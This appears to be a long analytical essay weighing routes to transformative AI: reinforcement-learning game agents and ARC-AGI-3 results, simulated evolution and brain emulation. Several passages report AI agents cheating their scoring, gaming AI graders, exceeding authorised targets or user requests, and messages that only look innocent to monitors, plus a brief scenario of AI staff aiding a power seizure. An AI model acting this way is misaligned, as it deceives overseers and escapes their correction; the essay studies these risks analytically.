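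A small group planning to seize power would benefit from a tireless AI staff that could research, write software and coordinate many tasks in secret. Present agents would be risky to rely on, because they misread instructions and choose poor priorities, and a plot has few chances to correct its mistakes. Those same weaknesses mean they could not yet run a permanent institution. They might help a faction damage public reasoning by holding millions of conversations at once, but the effects on opinion mostly fade, and organising more copies does not solve that problem.

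The contest between organisations would create a particular risk of producing AI that nobody can align. If one in a million of its 2.5 billion trials produced a way to cheat the scoring, that would happen about 2,500 times, and the contest would copy those cheats into later generations. People could read the messages between the agents, which is an advantage over a single model whose reasoning is hidden in its parameters. But penalising suspicious-looking messages would also favour organisations whose messages merely looked innocent.

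Pachocki has proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss alone would encourage companies to do more of it. Such a limit would also fail to constrain organisations of models, because a company could add functions, agents and generations of selection without changing the underlying model's loss.

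## Assessing agents trained by trial and error in many environments

OmegaStar, the first programme on Kokotajlo's list, would use the extra computation to play games. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo imagines AlphaStar with a network ten million times bigger, about the size of a human brain. OmegaStar would learn all of the roughly 30,000 games in the online store Steam, practising each as much as AlphaStar practised StarCraft.

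AlphaStar had about 140 million parameters. OmegaStar has ten million times as many, or 1.4 × 10^15, slightly above the top of Carlsmith's range for the number of synapses in the brain. Training the larger network the same way takes 10^30 FLOP per game instead of 10^23, so 30,000 games take 3 × 10^34 FLOP. Kokotajlo gives the total as 10^34, but either figure leaves most of the 10^35 FLOP unused. OmegaStar uses some of the rest to predict text, hidden parts of pictures and the next moments of videos. It also chats with billions of people in a game where the goal is to keep them engaged.

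This budget assumes that the bigger network needs no more practice than the small one. Kokotajlo assumes this because larger models seem to need less data to reach a given level of performance. But matching AlphaStar is a low target for a brain-sized network. If practice had to grow in proportion to the network, as Hoffmann and colleagues found for language models' training data, each game would need ten million times as much practice. That would take 10^37 FLOP per game, a hundred times the whole budget. OmegaStar fits the budget only if the network needs much less practice than that, for example because what it learns in one game helps it in the next.

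### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and sometimes receives a number called a reward. Its policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *r*s are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. After each attempt, the training algorithm makes actions more likely if they led to a better return than expected, and less likely if they led to a worse one. The designers don't have to know the right actions in advance, so the agent can discover strategies they never thought of. For the same reason, it can learn to collect the reward in ways they didn't want.

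Kokotajlo suggests that a network as large as OmegaStar's might acquire general skills instead of learning a separate policy for each game. Its size alone wouldn't make this happen, because dividing its parameters equally among 30,000 games would give each game over 300 times as many as AlphaStar had, enough to learn every game separately. The variety of games is a better reason to expect general skills, since the habit of testing what each button does is useful in every game, while an opening memorised for one is useless in the others.

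### DeepMind's experiments with variety

AlphaStar offered little evidence of transfer. By late 2019 it ranked above 99.8% of StarCraft II players on the official ladder, but it used a separate network for each of the game's three races and couldn't play anything else. It had also begun by imitating about a million human games.

In 2021 DeepMind directly tested the effect of varied training with XLand, a three-dimensional virtual world in which software generates the landscape and the goals. The final agents practised on 3.4 million tasks, and the training system kept choosing ones that were neither too easy nor too hard for them. They then earned some reward on almost every task in a hand-made set they had never practised, which included versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. When an agent had no ready solution, it would often move objects around until something worked.

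The successor, AdA (2023), had a better memory and faced tasks with hidden rules. It worked out the rules of a new task within a few attempts, about as quickly as people did. It also improved with a larger network, a longer memory and a wider variety of training tasks. These results were the best early evidence for OmegaStar's premise, but the new tasks had the same physics and controls as the training tasks.

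Gato (2022) covered a much wider range of tasks. A single DeepMind network with 1.2 billion parameters played Atari games, captioned images and stacked blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of 604 tasks. But Gato learned mainly by copying records of specialist agents, not by trial and error. Its training also didn't always help it learn new tasks. On an Atari boxing game that DeepMind had held back, a network that started from scratch learned better than one already trained on the other tasks.

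### The merger with language models

The XLand agents had to learn everything by interacting with their environments, whereas the text used to train language models already covers facts like keys opening doors and guards patrolling. From 2024, OpenAI and its competitors also trained language models by trial and error, first on mathematics and programming problems and then on tasks that involve clicking, typing and running software.

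OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7) have in effect become one route. A model gains knowledge by predicting text and learns by trial and error to use that knowledge to complete tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model's abilities to both kinds of training. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

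Game-playing agents have changed in the same way. Google DeepMind built SIMA 2 (2025) around its Gemini language model. The agent plays three-dimensional games by looking at the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. It roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate of 31%, and it could follow instructions in games it hadn't trained on. It could also practise in those games without human help, because Gemini set the tasks and scored the attempts. SIMA 2 still had a short memory and struggled with long tasks. It was usually told what to do, so its results are weak evidence of whether an agent can find the goal for itself.

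### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test in which the player must learn games without instructions. Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player has up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell, and must find out by experimenting what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

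The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable objects, and tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. They also considered two games too similar if one program could play both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs. They published 25 games as examples and kept 110 harder ones private, whose rules mostly don't appear in the public set.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs:

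level score = (actions a good human player needed ÷ actions the AI needed)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Extra credit for beating the human is limited, unfinished levels score nothing, and later levels count for more.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. A score near 100% is therefore well above average human performance.

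| Model | Date (2026) | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's results for the November model.

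With the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model grasps a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, though ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even after it could finish the games. Astra kept notes in its own compact notation, recording where things were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote a route-finder for a maze game, then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols.

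### Why the two scores differ

Both set-ups use the same model but give it different memory. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes in its replies. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's private reasoning from move to move and summarises the history when it gets too long.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much the set-up can affect a model's score. With the standard set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again before every move, and it could no longer see its oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI preserved the model's reasoning between moves and summarised the history, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much.

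ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra also suggest that memory explains most of the gap. The model scored 96.7% with the adapted set-up and reasoning set to "none", but only 62.7% without that set-up at the highest reasoning setting.

The adapted set-up doesn't appear to give the model hints about the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, told critics he accepts general settings available to every customer but rejects software built for the test. Such software can be very misleading. One program raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

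The 100% is therefore a fair measure of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do with a good memory, and the 70.3% shows that it often fails to write down what it will need later. That weakness could matter in a job lasting weeks, where its notes may be the only record of its earlier work. Mixing scores from the two set-ups also makes progress look faster than it was. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses that GPT-6 Astra's widely quoted 99.9% depended on OpenAI's own set-up. In a like-for-like comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement for two months.

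It is less clear that practice in many environments caused the improvement. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores above 97% for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but only 2.55% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small. That model scored 81.7% on the older ARC-AGI-2 test of static puzzles, so skill at those evidently isn't enough to do well on the new test. The leading companies may have better models, or they may have trained them on many similar games. The foundation suspects that something like this happened with its earlier tests. Gemini 3, for instance, used the tests' colour code in its reasoning without having been given it.

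Even if the companies trained on similar games, the private games were still new to the models, so the result would support a limited version of OmegaStar's premise. It would be weaker evidence that the skill extends beyond puzzle games.

### Feedback, the physical world and cost

StarCraft was unusually convenient for training agents. Its publisher provided an interface for programs and an archive of human games, and every match ended with a clear result. Most games on Steam have no such interface, and many have no score. Useful work is often even harder to train on, because it can take months to find out whether a decision was right.

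Rare success also makes learning slow. A pass or fail gives the most information, one bit, when the agent succeeds half the time. An attempt gives about 0.08 bits on average if the agent succeeds once in 100 tries, and about 0.0015 bits if it succeeds once in 10,000. ARC-AGI-3 levels are meant to be solvable by random play no more than once in 10,000 tries, so an agent that knew nothing might play thousands of times before its first reward. Language models avoid much of this problem because their first guesses are already sensible.

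Like teams of language models, these agents still need a reliable way to check success, and *ARC-AGI-3* points out that building such checks for a new field is expensive. Having another model judge the work is cheaper, but the agent then learns to score well with that model. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which is often not what the user wanted. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), who has long criticised reliance on neural networks alone, expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks.

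Carrying skills into the physical world is another difficulty. ARC-AGI-3 games wait for the player's next move, whereas physical tasks can require fast reactions, such as catching a falling cup. China's Yicai reports in *Astra上线近90天后，机器人“大脑”企业心态变了* (第一财经, 2026) that robot makers have used GPT-6 Astra to control arms that pick up blocks and draw. They found it good at planning long tasks, but slow, expensive to run and not yet capable of delicate handling. Several are therefore combining it with their own models, using Astra to plan and other software to control the movements. Difficulty with physical tasks limits what such agents can do in factories and homes for now, but it matters much less for work done entirely on computers, and automating that work could be enough to transform the economy.

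The return on extra computation is the hardest of these problems to judge from outside. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones trained agents to play the board game Hex and found that the performance they reached with a fixed amount of computation fell predictably as the board grew. The computation used to train AlphaStar is therefore a poor guide to the amount needed for harder environments. Ord estimated in 2025, from OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model, that matching the gain from using 100 times as much computation to answer questions took about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Developers could make such increases while reinforcement learning was a small part of training, but they can't keep multiplying it once it takes up much of the budget. OpenAI hasn't published the figures that would show whether GPT-6 Astra's training was more efficient.

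But an agent may not need to train separately on each new game. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that plays ARC-AGI-3 by recording its hypotheses, confirmed rules and useful scripts in files. It uses a freely available language model and does no training on the test games. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard after nine hours on a single graphics chip. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning entry in the final results scored 72.56%.

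A chip that performed 10^15 operations a second would do about 3 × 10^19 in nine hours, while Kokotajlo allowed 10^30 for each game. This comparison overstates the saving, because it leaves out the compute used to train the language model and because these games are far simpler than StarCraft. Frieder also built the system for this contest. Still, the result suggests that OmegaStar's plan to practise each game at length is wasteful, and that a broadly trained model can learn many new games just by taking notes. The route's prospects now depend less on reaching 10^35 FLOP than on finding good feedback for work that nobody can score automatically.

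### Goal-directed agents and the point of no return

An agent is trained to bring about a result, whereas a pure text predictor is trained to match what people wrote, regardless of the consequences. Getting around a restriction may be the easiest way for an agent to achieve its result, so AI that nobody can align is a more immediate danger on this route than with pure text predictors.

OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond their authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did, so better agents evidently don't have to behave worse. But this is one test of one kind of misbehaviour, and Mowshowitz considers the newer GPT-6.2 Astra "pretty misaligned", partly because it often does more than the user asked.

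A chess program has a goal but threatens nobody, because a goal isn't dangerous in itself and the program knows only about chess. Agents that combine a game-player's pursuit of goals with a language model's broad knowledge are likely to reach a point of no return sooner than either kind of system would have alone. They can also do the jobs of clerks, officials and programmers instead of just advising them, which makes both entrenchment and a seizure of power easier. If a company trained an agent to hold the attention of billions of people, as Kokotajlo imagined, the agent would be rewarded for keeping them engaged even if that damaged their judgment.

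The adapted set-up for ARC-AGI-3 also preserves reasoning that ARC Prize cannot read, whereas it can read the notes a model writes in the standard set-up. OpenAI could give auditors access to that reasoning. Until it does, outsiders who insisted on an agent they could fully follow would have to accept a score of 70.3% instead of 100% on this test. A company competing for customers has little reason to accept a similar loss of performance in its products.

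## Assessing simulated evolution and simulated brains

Language models and game-playing agents use much the same kind of neural network. If that kind of network lacks something essential, both routes might fail however much computation developers add. Two other programmes on Kokotajlo's list, simulated evolution and simulated brains, could still work. Evolution produced human intelligence by blind search, so a simulation of it might find the missing ingredient without anyone knowing what to look for. The human brain already has that ingredient, so a close enough copy might have it too.

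### The cost of repeating evolution

Kokotajlo's evolutionary programme in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* is Crystal Nights, named after a short story. Developers build a planet-sized virtual world with realistic physics and stock it with many kinds of simple creature. Each creature has virtual genes, which are pieces of code for building its body and mind, and offspring inherit a combination of their parents' genes. The world then runs for up to a billion years of game time.

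Cotra's estimate for repeating evolution, 10^41 FLOP, is the highest of her biological anchors. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes how she reached it:

total FLOP = seconds since the first neurons × FLOP per second in all nervous systems

The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which is on the order of 10^16 seconds. Cotra used nematodes, a group of tiny worms, to estimate how much computation all nervous systems performed per second. About 10^21 nematodes are alive at any time, and she assumed that each nervous system performs 10^4 FLOP per second, for a total of 10^25. Today's seven billion people perform nearly as much, at 10^15 FLOP per second each, but there were no people for most of the past 600 million years. Cotra therefore treated the nematode total as typical of the whole period, and multiplying it by 10^16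 seconds gives 10^41 FLOP.

Kokotajlo's limit of 10^35 FLOP is a millionth of that. At 10^25 FLOP per second, it would cover only about 300 years of evolution, so Crystal Nights has to be a million times more efficient than nature.

### Whether the savings multiply to a million

Kokotajlo thinks this might be achievable because evolution was not trying to produce intelligence. He suggests several ways to save computation:

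- Start with large-brained land animals that reproduce sexually, and skip the long history of worms.
- Make large brains cheap. Virtual creatures don't have to feed their neurons or fit their heads through a birth canal. They could also come back to life after dying, or pass on some of what they have learned to their offspring.
- Select for intelligence directly. The world could contain monoliths that give out food to creatures that solve puzzles, and some might even teach English. People bred dogs much faster than wolves evolved, and Kokotajlo expects a similar gain here.
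- Speed up the search by raising the mutation rate, stopping wasteful contests such as the one for bigger antlers, and intervening when a species stops improving.

He gives a number only for the better starting point, which he thinks could plausibly save at least one or two orders of magnitude of compute. The other three changes would then have to reduce compute by a combined factor of 10,000 to 100,000, or about 20 to 50 each. If each of those three saved only a factor of ten, Crystal Nights would still need 10 to 100 times too much compute.

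Multiplying the factors also counts some savings twice. For example, a breeder who picks the most intelligent creatures has already removed most of the penalty for a brain that uses a lot of energy, so reducing that energy use adds less than it would in the wild. Raising the mutation rate helps only up to a point, because most mutations that have any effect are harmful, and too many destroy useful genes faster than selection can preserve them. Dog breeders also worked largely with variation that wolves already had, whereas Crystal Nights requires new abilities to evolve.

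Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, consider similar savings and add that animals in very dangerous surroundings gain little from learning because they die too soon to use it. They expect large savings but write that, for all anyone knows, these could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. *Crystal Nights* needs six, so the total is plausible, but nobody has shown that it is likely.

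### Starting from a chimpanzee

A sufficiently advanced starting point could save far more than two orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo later asked how many chimpanzees a breeding programme would need to produce another species as intelligent as people. He argued that if the answer is less than a trillion, Crystal Nights should work, provided it starts with something about as smart as a chimpanzee.

Simulating the brains of a trillion chimpanzees for ten years each would roughly fit the compute budget. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a person's, so if computation is proportional to brain size, it would perform about 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Ten years would take 10^23 FLOP, and a trillion such simulations would take 10^35.

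Natural evolution may not have needed many more than a trillion animals. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about six million years ago, or 240,000 generations if each lasted 25 years. A trillion animals would provide about four million per generation. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the human population before farming was under ten million. Simulating ten million human-sized brains for six million years would take about 2 × 10^36 FLOP. That is only 20 times the limit, so a population of 500,000 would fit within it. A breeder who selected for intelligence could probably do better than natural evolution.

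The difficulty with Crystal Nights is creating a creature with a chimpanzee's abilities. The proposal is meant for the case where the neural networks of 2020 lack something that brains have, but its designers would build the first creatures from those networks. A creature could therefore have as many connections as a chimpanzee's brain without having a chimpanzee's abilities. If the missing ingredient evolved between worms and apes, the simulation would have to repeat that part of evolutionary history, which accounts for nearly all of the 10^41 FLOP. If developers could instead train an agent such as OmegaStar to a chimpanzee's general level, the route would depend on OmegaStar's success, and they might not need evolution for the remaining steps.

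There is also little experimental evidence that a larger simulation would keep producing smarter creatures. Since the early 1990s, researchers have run small simulated worlds in which programs evolve. The programs have evolved parasitism and other surprising strategies, but the worlds have tended to stop producing anything strikingly new. No one has a scaling law for artificial evolution like the ones for language models.

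### Later estimates and the cost of a world

Cotra's calculation covers the creatures' nervous systems but not their surroundings. Sempere objects that a simulation must compute what each creature sees and touches before it can compute what the creature's neurons do. His example of a world that takes little compute to simulate is the computer game Minecraft, which needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second. Simulating a planet with a detailed atmosphere could be beyond today's supercomputers.

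Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* calculates that running a Minecraft world for a billion years would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and a standard atmospheric simulation about 4 × 10^29. Both are far less than 10^35. But one copy of Minecraft simulates the area around one player, not a planet with 10^21 worms. If each worm needed that much simulated environment, the environment would take 50 million times as much compute as the worm's nervous system. For an animal with a chimpanzee-sized brain, it would add only about 0.2%. Sempere's objection is therefore much more serious for a simulation that starts with worms than for one that starts with apes.

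Ahuja and Schmidt also collect other people's estimates. Erdil used a physical limit on computing per unit of energy to calculate how much computing the sunlight reaching Earth could support, then lowered the result because living things fall far short of that limit. Ahuja and Schmidt repeated this calculation using the efficiency of the human brain and of the whole human body. The blogger Meandering Moose instead estimated the computing needed to simulate life and its environment atom by atom.

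| Estimate | What it is based on | Total FLOP | Multiple of 10^35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt, body | Solar energy, used as efficiently as a human body uses it | 2 × 10^40 | 200,000 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, brain | Solar energy, used as efficiently as a human brain uses it | 6 × 10^40 | 600,000 |
| Cotra | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 1 million |
| Erdil | Solar energy and the physical limit, adjusted downwards | 10^45 | 10 billion |
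| Meandering Moose | Every atom, at 1 FLOP per second each | 10^60 | 10^25 |
| Shulman and Bostrom | Up to 10^25 neurons over a billion years, at several levels of detail | 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 | 3,000 to 3 × 10^16 |

The lower estimates don't make Crystal Nights much more feasible, since even 2 × 10^40 FLOP would have to be reduced 200,000-fold. The atom-by-atom estimate is a poor guide because a creature can learn to plan in a world without realistic chemistry. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. The uncertainty about how much detail a simulated neuron needs is harder to dismiss, and it accounts for most of the enormous range in their estimates.

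### How lucky evolution was

All these figures assume that one run of evolution would be enough to produce intelligence, which Shulman and Bostrom question. Whether intelligence arises on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, anyone who investigates will find that it evolved on their own planet, because otherwise they wouldn't be there. Our existence may therefore show only that evolution can produce intelligence, not that it probably would again. If evolution on Earth was very lucky, developers would have to simulate many planets to repeat its success.

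Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Under one principle, the self-indication assumption, people should favour theories on which more observers like them exist. Far more such observers exist if intelligence evolves easily, so the principle supports that view almost regardless of the other evidence. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will find this objectionable, because it leads to a strong conclusion about biology from hardly any biological evidence.

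Under the self-sampling assumption, people instead reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. All those observers come from planets where evolution produced observers, so people's existence doesn't help settle the question. They have to look at details of the evolutionary record that could have been different.

One such detail is that complex behaviour evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses developed memory and tool use separately from us, and crows and elephants also became intelligent on their own branches. So getting from a worm to a crow probably doesn't take extraordinary luck. But octopuses, crows and elephants never reached a human level, and their brains might work in ways that further evolution could not easily improve. Some older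 fossil data suggest that land animals' brains hardly grew relative to their bodies until an asteroid wiped out most dinosaurs. If so, people, crows and elephants may all owe their intelligence to the same lucky accident, though this wouldn't explain the intelligence of octopuses.

Timing provides other evidence. Call a step in evolution hard if it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. Shulman and Bostrom use the economist Robin Hanson's analogy of people who have one hour to pick several locks by trial and error. Among the few who succeed, a lock that would normally take 100 hours takes about as long as one that would normally take ten, because anyone who spent longer on it ran out of time. The hard locks therefore end up spread fairly evenly over the hour, and so does the time left at the end. For evolution, this gives:

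share of successful planets finishing as early as Earth ≈ (time taken ÷ total habitable time)^number of hard steps

Intelligent life took about 4.5 billion years to evolve on Earth, which will remain habitable for perhaps another 1.1 billion. If evolving intelligence requires seven hard steps, about 21% of the planets that succeed would do so this early. If it requires 20, about 1% would. So evolution on Earth could have depended on a few lucky events, but probably not on hundreds.

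How much selection effects matter for Crystal Nights depends on how many hard steps came after the point where the simulation starts. If seven hard steps were spread evenly over 4.5 billion years, about one would fall in the 600 million years since the first neurons. It would be a remarkable coincidence if two fell in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Ahuja and Schmidt cite Erdil's estimate that luck could raise the total by up to six orders of magnitude, or not at all if the abilities that matter are all recent. Selection effects are therefore a serious problem for a simulation that starts with worms, but a small one for a simulation that starts with chimpanzees. The chimpanzee version has the separate problem of producing simulated chimpanzees to start from.

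### Evolution with a language model in charge

Developers already use evolutionary search, but not in this form. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, language models propose changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best programs become the starting point for further changes. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previously known method.

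AlphaEvolve takes far fewer trials than random mutation because its language models have learned from human programmers which changes are worth trying. It also requires someone to write a test for the desired result. In Crystal Nights, mutations are random and the creatures' survival is the test, so the search could in principle find a kind of mind nobody had imagined. AlphaEvolve's success is good evidence for using language models in research, but weak evidence about whether evolution by random mutation would work. If language models lack an essential ingredient, a search that relies on their suggestions might miss it too.

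### The cost of simulating a brain

In Neuromorph, developers scan a person's brain as well as they can and build a simulation that matches the scan. They fill in everything the scan doesn't show with random but biologically plausible details. They then run the simulated brain for a year of simulated time to see whether it learns anything interesting, adjust the details, and try again.

Kokotajlo bases the cost on the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for how a neuron's voltage changes as channels in its membrane open and close. The model takes about 1.2 million FLOP per second for each neuron. With 86 billion neurons:

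- One brain needs about 10^17 FLOP per second, a hundred times Carlsmith's central estimate.
- One simulated year takes about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or up to 10^25 with a body and a virtual environment.
- A search through 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains covers ten billion simulated years and takes between 3 × 10^34 and 10^35 FLOP.

The number of trials depends heavily on how detailed the simulated neurons must be. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that models dividing each neuron into many compartments need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation. The same budget would then cover between 3 million and 30 million simulated years. The trials may also have to be longer, because developers could learn little from a one-year-old's behavior about whether they had found a mind capable of science. If each simulated brain needed a 20-year upbringing, developers could run about 1.5 billion of them even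 with the simpler neurons.

Still, a single trial already takes little compute by the standards of AI companies, and developers mainly lack a brain design to run. A hundred days on the largest known AI data centre would be enough to run over a thousand simulated years at the Hodgkin–Huxley level.

### What scientists would need to know

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* separates scanning, which records how a particular brain is wired, from functionalisation, which means learning the rules by which neurons compute and change. A scan is like a file of a neural network's parameters, which is useless without the program that runs it. Neuromorph doesn't need to capture anyone's memories accurately, so it can work with poorer scans than an attempt to copy a particular person. But it depends more on the rules, because the simulated brain has to learn almost everything.

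The largest piece of human brain that researchers have imaged in enough detail to see individual synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of a whole brain. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the scan produced 1.4 petabytes of data and contains about 16,000 cells, but people had fully checked the tracing of only 104 cells in the original release. Experts spent over three and a half hours correcting the tracing of each neuron. At that rate, checking a whole human brain would take about 150 million years of full-time work.

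The cost of mapping a neuron is falling quickly, though, from about $16,500 in the first complete map of a worm's nervous system, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) expects about $1 per neuron by around 2030, which would bring the total below $100 billion. A mouse brain is a more realistic goal. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, of $200 million to $300 million for the images and another $7 billion to $21 billion for people to check the tracing. AI has since taken over much of the checking, so the second figure is probably out of date.

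A simulation needs more than wiring. The electron microscopes that produce most wiring maps show little about which chemicals a neuron releases, which receptors it has, or how its membrane channels are distributed, all of which affect when it fires. Scientists also can't record enough activity to infer these properties. They can record about a million neurons at once in a mouse, roughly 1% of its brain, and no one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at the same time.

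The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram for 40 years. In 2011, the OpenWorm project began trying to simulate the whole animal. Its virtual worm can crawl, but it can't learn or reproduce most of the animal's other behaviour. In 2023, researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the responses across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also influence one another through chemicals released outside the synapses.

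### Flies, mice and human-scale simulations

Simulations of the fruit fly have been more successful. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model by Shiu and colleagues (2024) with about 127,400 of the adult fly's neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Each virtual neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. The researchers took the connections from a complete map of a fly's brain and tuned only one number, the overall strength of a synapse. They activated the model's neurons for detecting sugar or touch and predicted how the circuits for feeding and grooming would respond. In comparisons with real flies, 91% of 164 predictions were correct.

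This result is striking for such simple neurons, and suggests that accurate wiring can make up for a lot of missing detail. But the virtual fly does not learn, its neurons fire only when stimulated, and it has no body. Other groups have built virtual flies that can walk and fly, but an ordinary artificial neural network controls the most agile of them.

Rodent simulations this detailed cover only parts of the brain. The Blue Brain Project modelled 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses in a rat's cortex, but it inferred most of the wiring from the shapes of neurons, so critics doubt that it reproduced the real circuits. The Allen Institute's 2020 model of a mouse's visual cortex has about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones, while a whole mouse brain has about 70 million. Simulating all 70 million in simplified form would take roughly 10^14 FLOP per second, which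 a single modern chip can supply. The bottleneck is memory, because the simulation would need one to two terabytes, several times what such a chip has.

Researchers have run simulations with as many neurons as a human brain. Lu and colleagues' Digital Twin Brain has 86 billion simplified neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, less than a third as many synapses as the human cortex alone. It runs on about 14,000 graphics chips and takes between 65 and 119 seconds to simulate one second. The researchers estimated its wiring from MRI and other brain scans, which can't show individual synapses. After they tuned it to match scans of people looking at pictures, it could partly predict how those people rated the pictures' emotional content, which is far short of understanding a picture or learning from it.

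As of late 2025, the simulations that best matched a real brain were of flies, and the human-sized ones contained very little information about how a human brain is wired. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* names a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. A trillion times more computation would not supply that data unless developers could use the extra computation to search for the missing details.

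### Searching for the missing details

Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) ran a small search of this kind, using essentially Neuromorph's method. They built a network of about 45,000 neurons from the wiring of the fly's visual system. They didn't know the neurons' electrical properties, so they set these by training the network to detect motion in film clips. The trained network reproduced much of what biologists had measured in real flies, including which cells respond to which direction of movement.

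It worked partly because neurons of the same type shared settings, so there were far fewer to find, and because film clips give immediate feedback. A human brain has at least 10^14 synapses. Ten billion pass-or-fail trials provide at most 10^10 bits of information, far too few to set each synapse separately. That might be enough to find general rules for how a brain grows and learns, since the human genome, which encodes such rules, contains about 6 × 10^9 bits. But almost every early trial would produce gibberish, and trials that nearly always fail provide far less than one bit each.

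Kokotajlo proposes using gradient descent, the method that trains ordinary neural networks, to get more from each trial. Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each setting would affect the result. New simulation software can do this for networks of virtual neurons, but nobody has done it for a human-sized brain over a simulated year. Over that length of time, a tiny early change might make all the later activity unpredictable.

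As in Amp(GPT-7)'s contest between bureaucracies, each generation also can't start until the one before it finishes, so buying more chips saves little time. Even if a simulated brain ran a thousand times faster than a real one, 100,000 generations of one simulated year each would take a century. The Digital Twin Brain would need at least 65 years for the first generation.

### What the two routes add

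A fallback route raises the overall probability only when the other routes fail, so the fallbacks matter most to people who doubt present methods. Suppose someone gives language models and trained agents an 85% chance of being enough with 10^35 FLOP. If Crystal Nights would work in a fifth of the remaining cases, it adds three percentage points. If Neuromorph would then work in a tenth of what is left, it adds about one more. For a sceptic who starts at 40%, the same assumptions add 12 points and then about five.

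A fifth and a tenth are rough guesses, but the evidence supports putting Crystal Nights ahead. It could plausibly reduce the computation needed by a factor of a million, though the most reliable way to do so assumes a starting creature that developers don't know how to build. Neuromorph needs experimental data as well as computation, and Kokotajlo later accepted that it was one of his less plausible programmes and added only a little to the total. Reasons for doubting the other routes could also lower both guesses. For example, someone who thinks AI can't learn good judgment without years of realistic experience should expect that experience to take a lot of computation for virtual creatures and simulated brains too.

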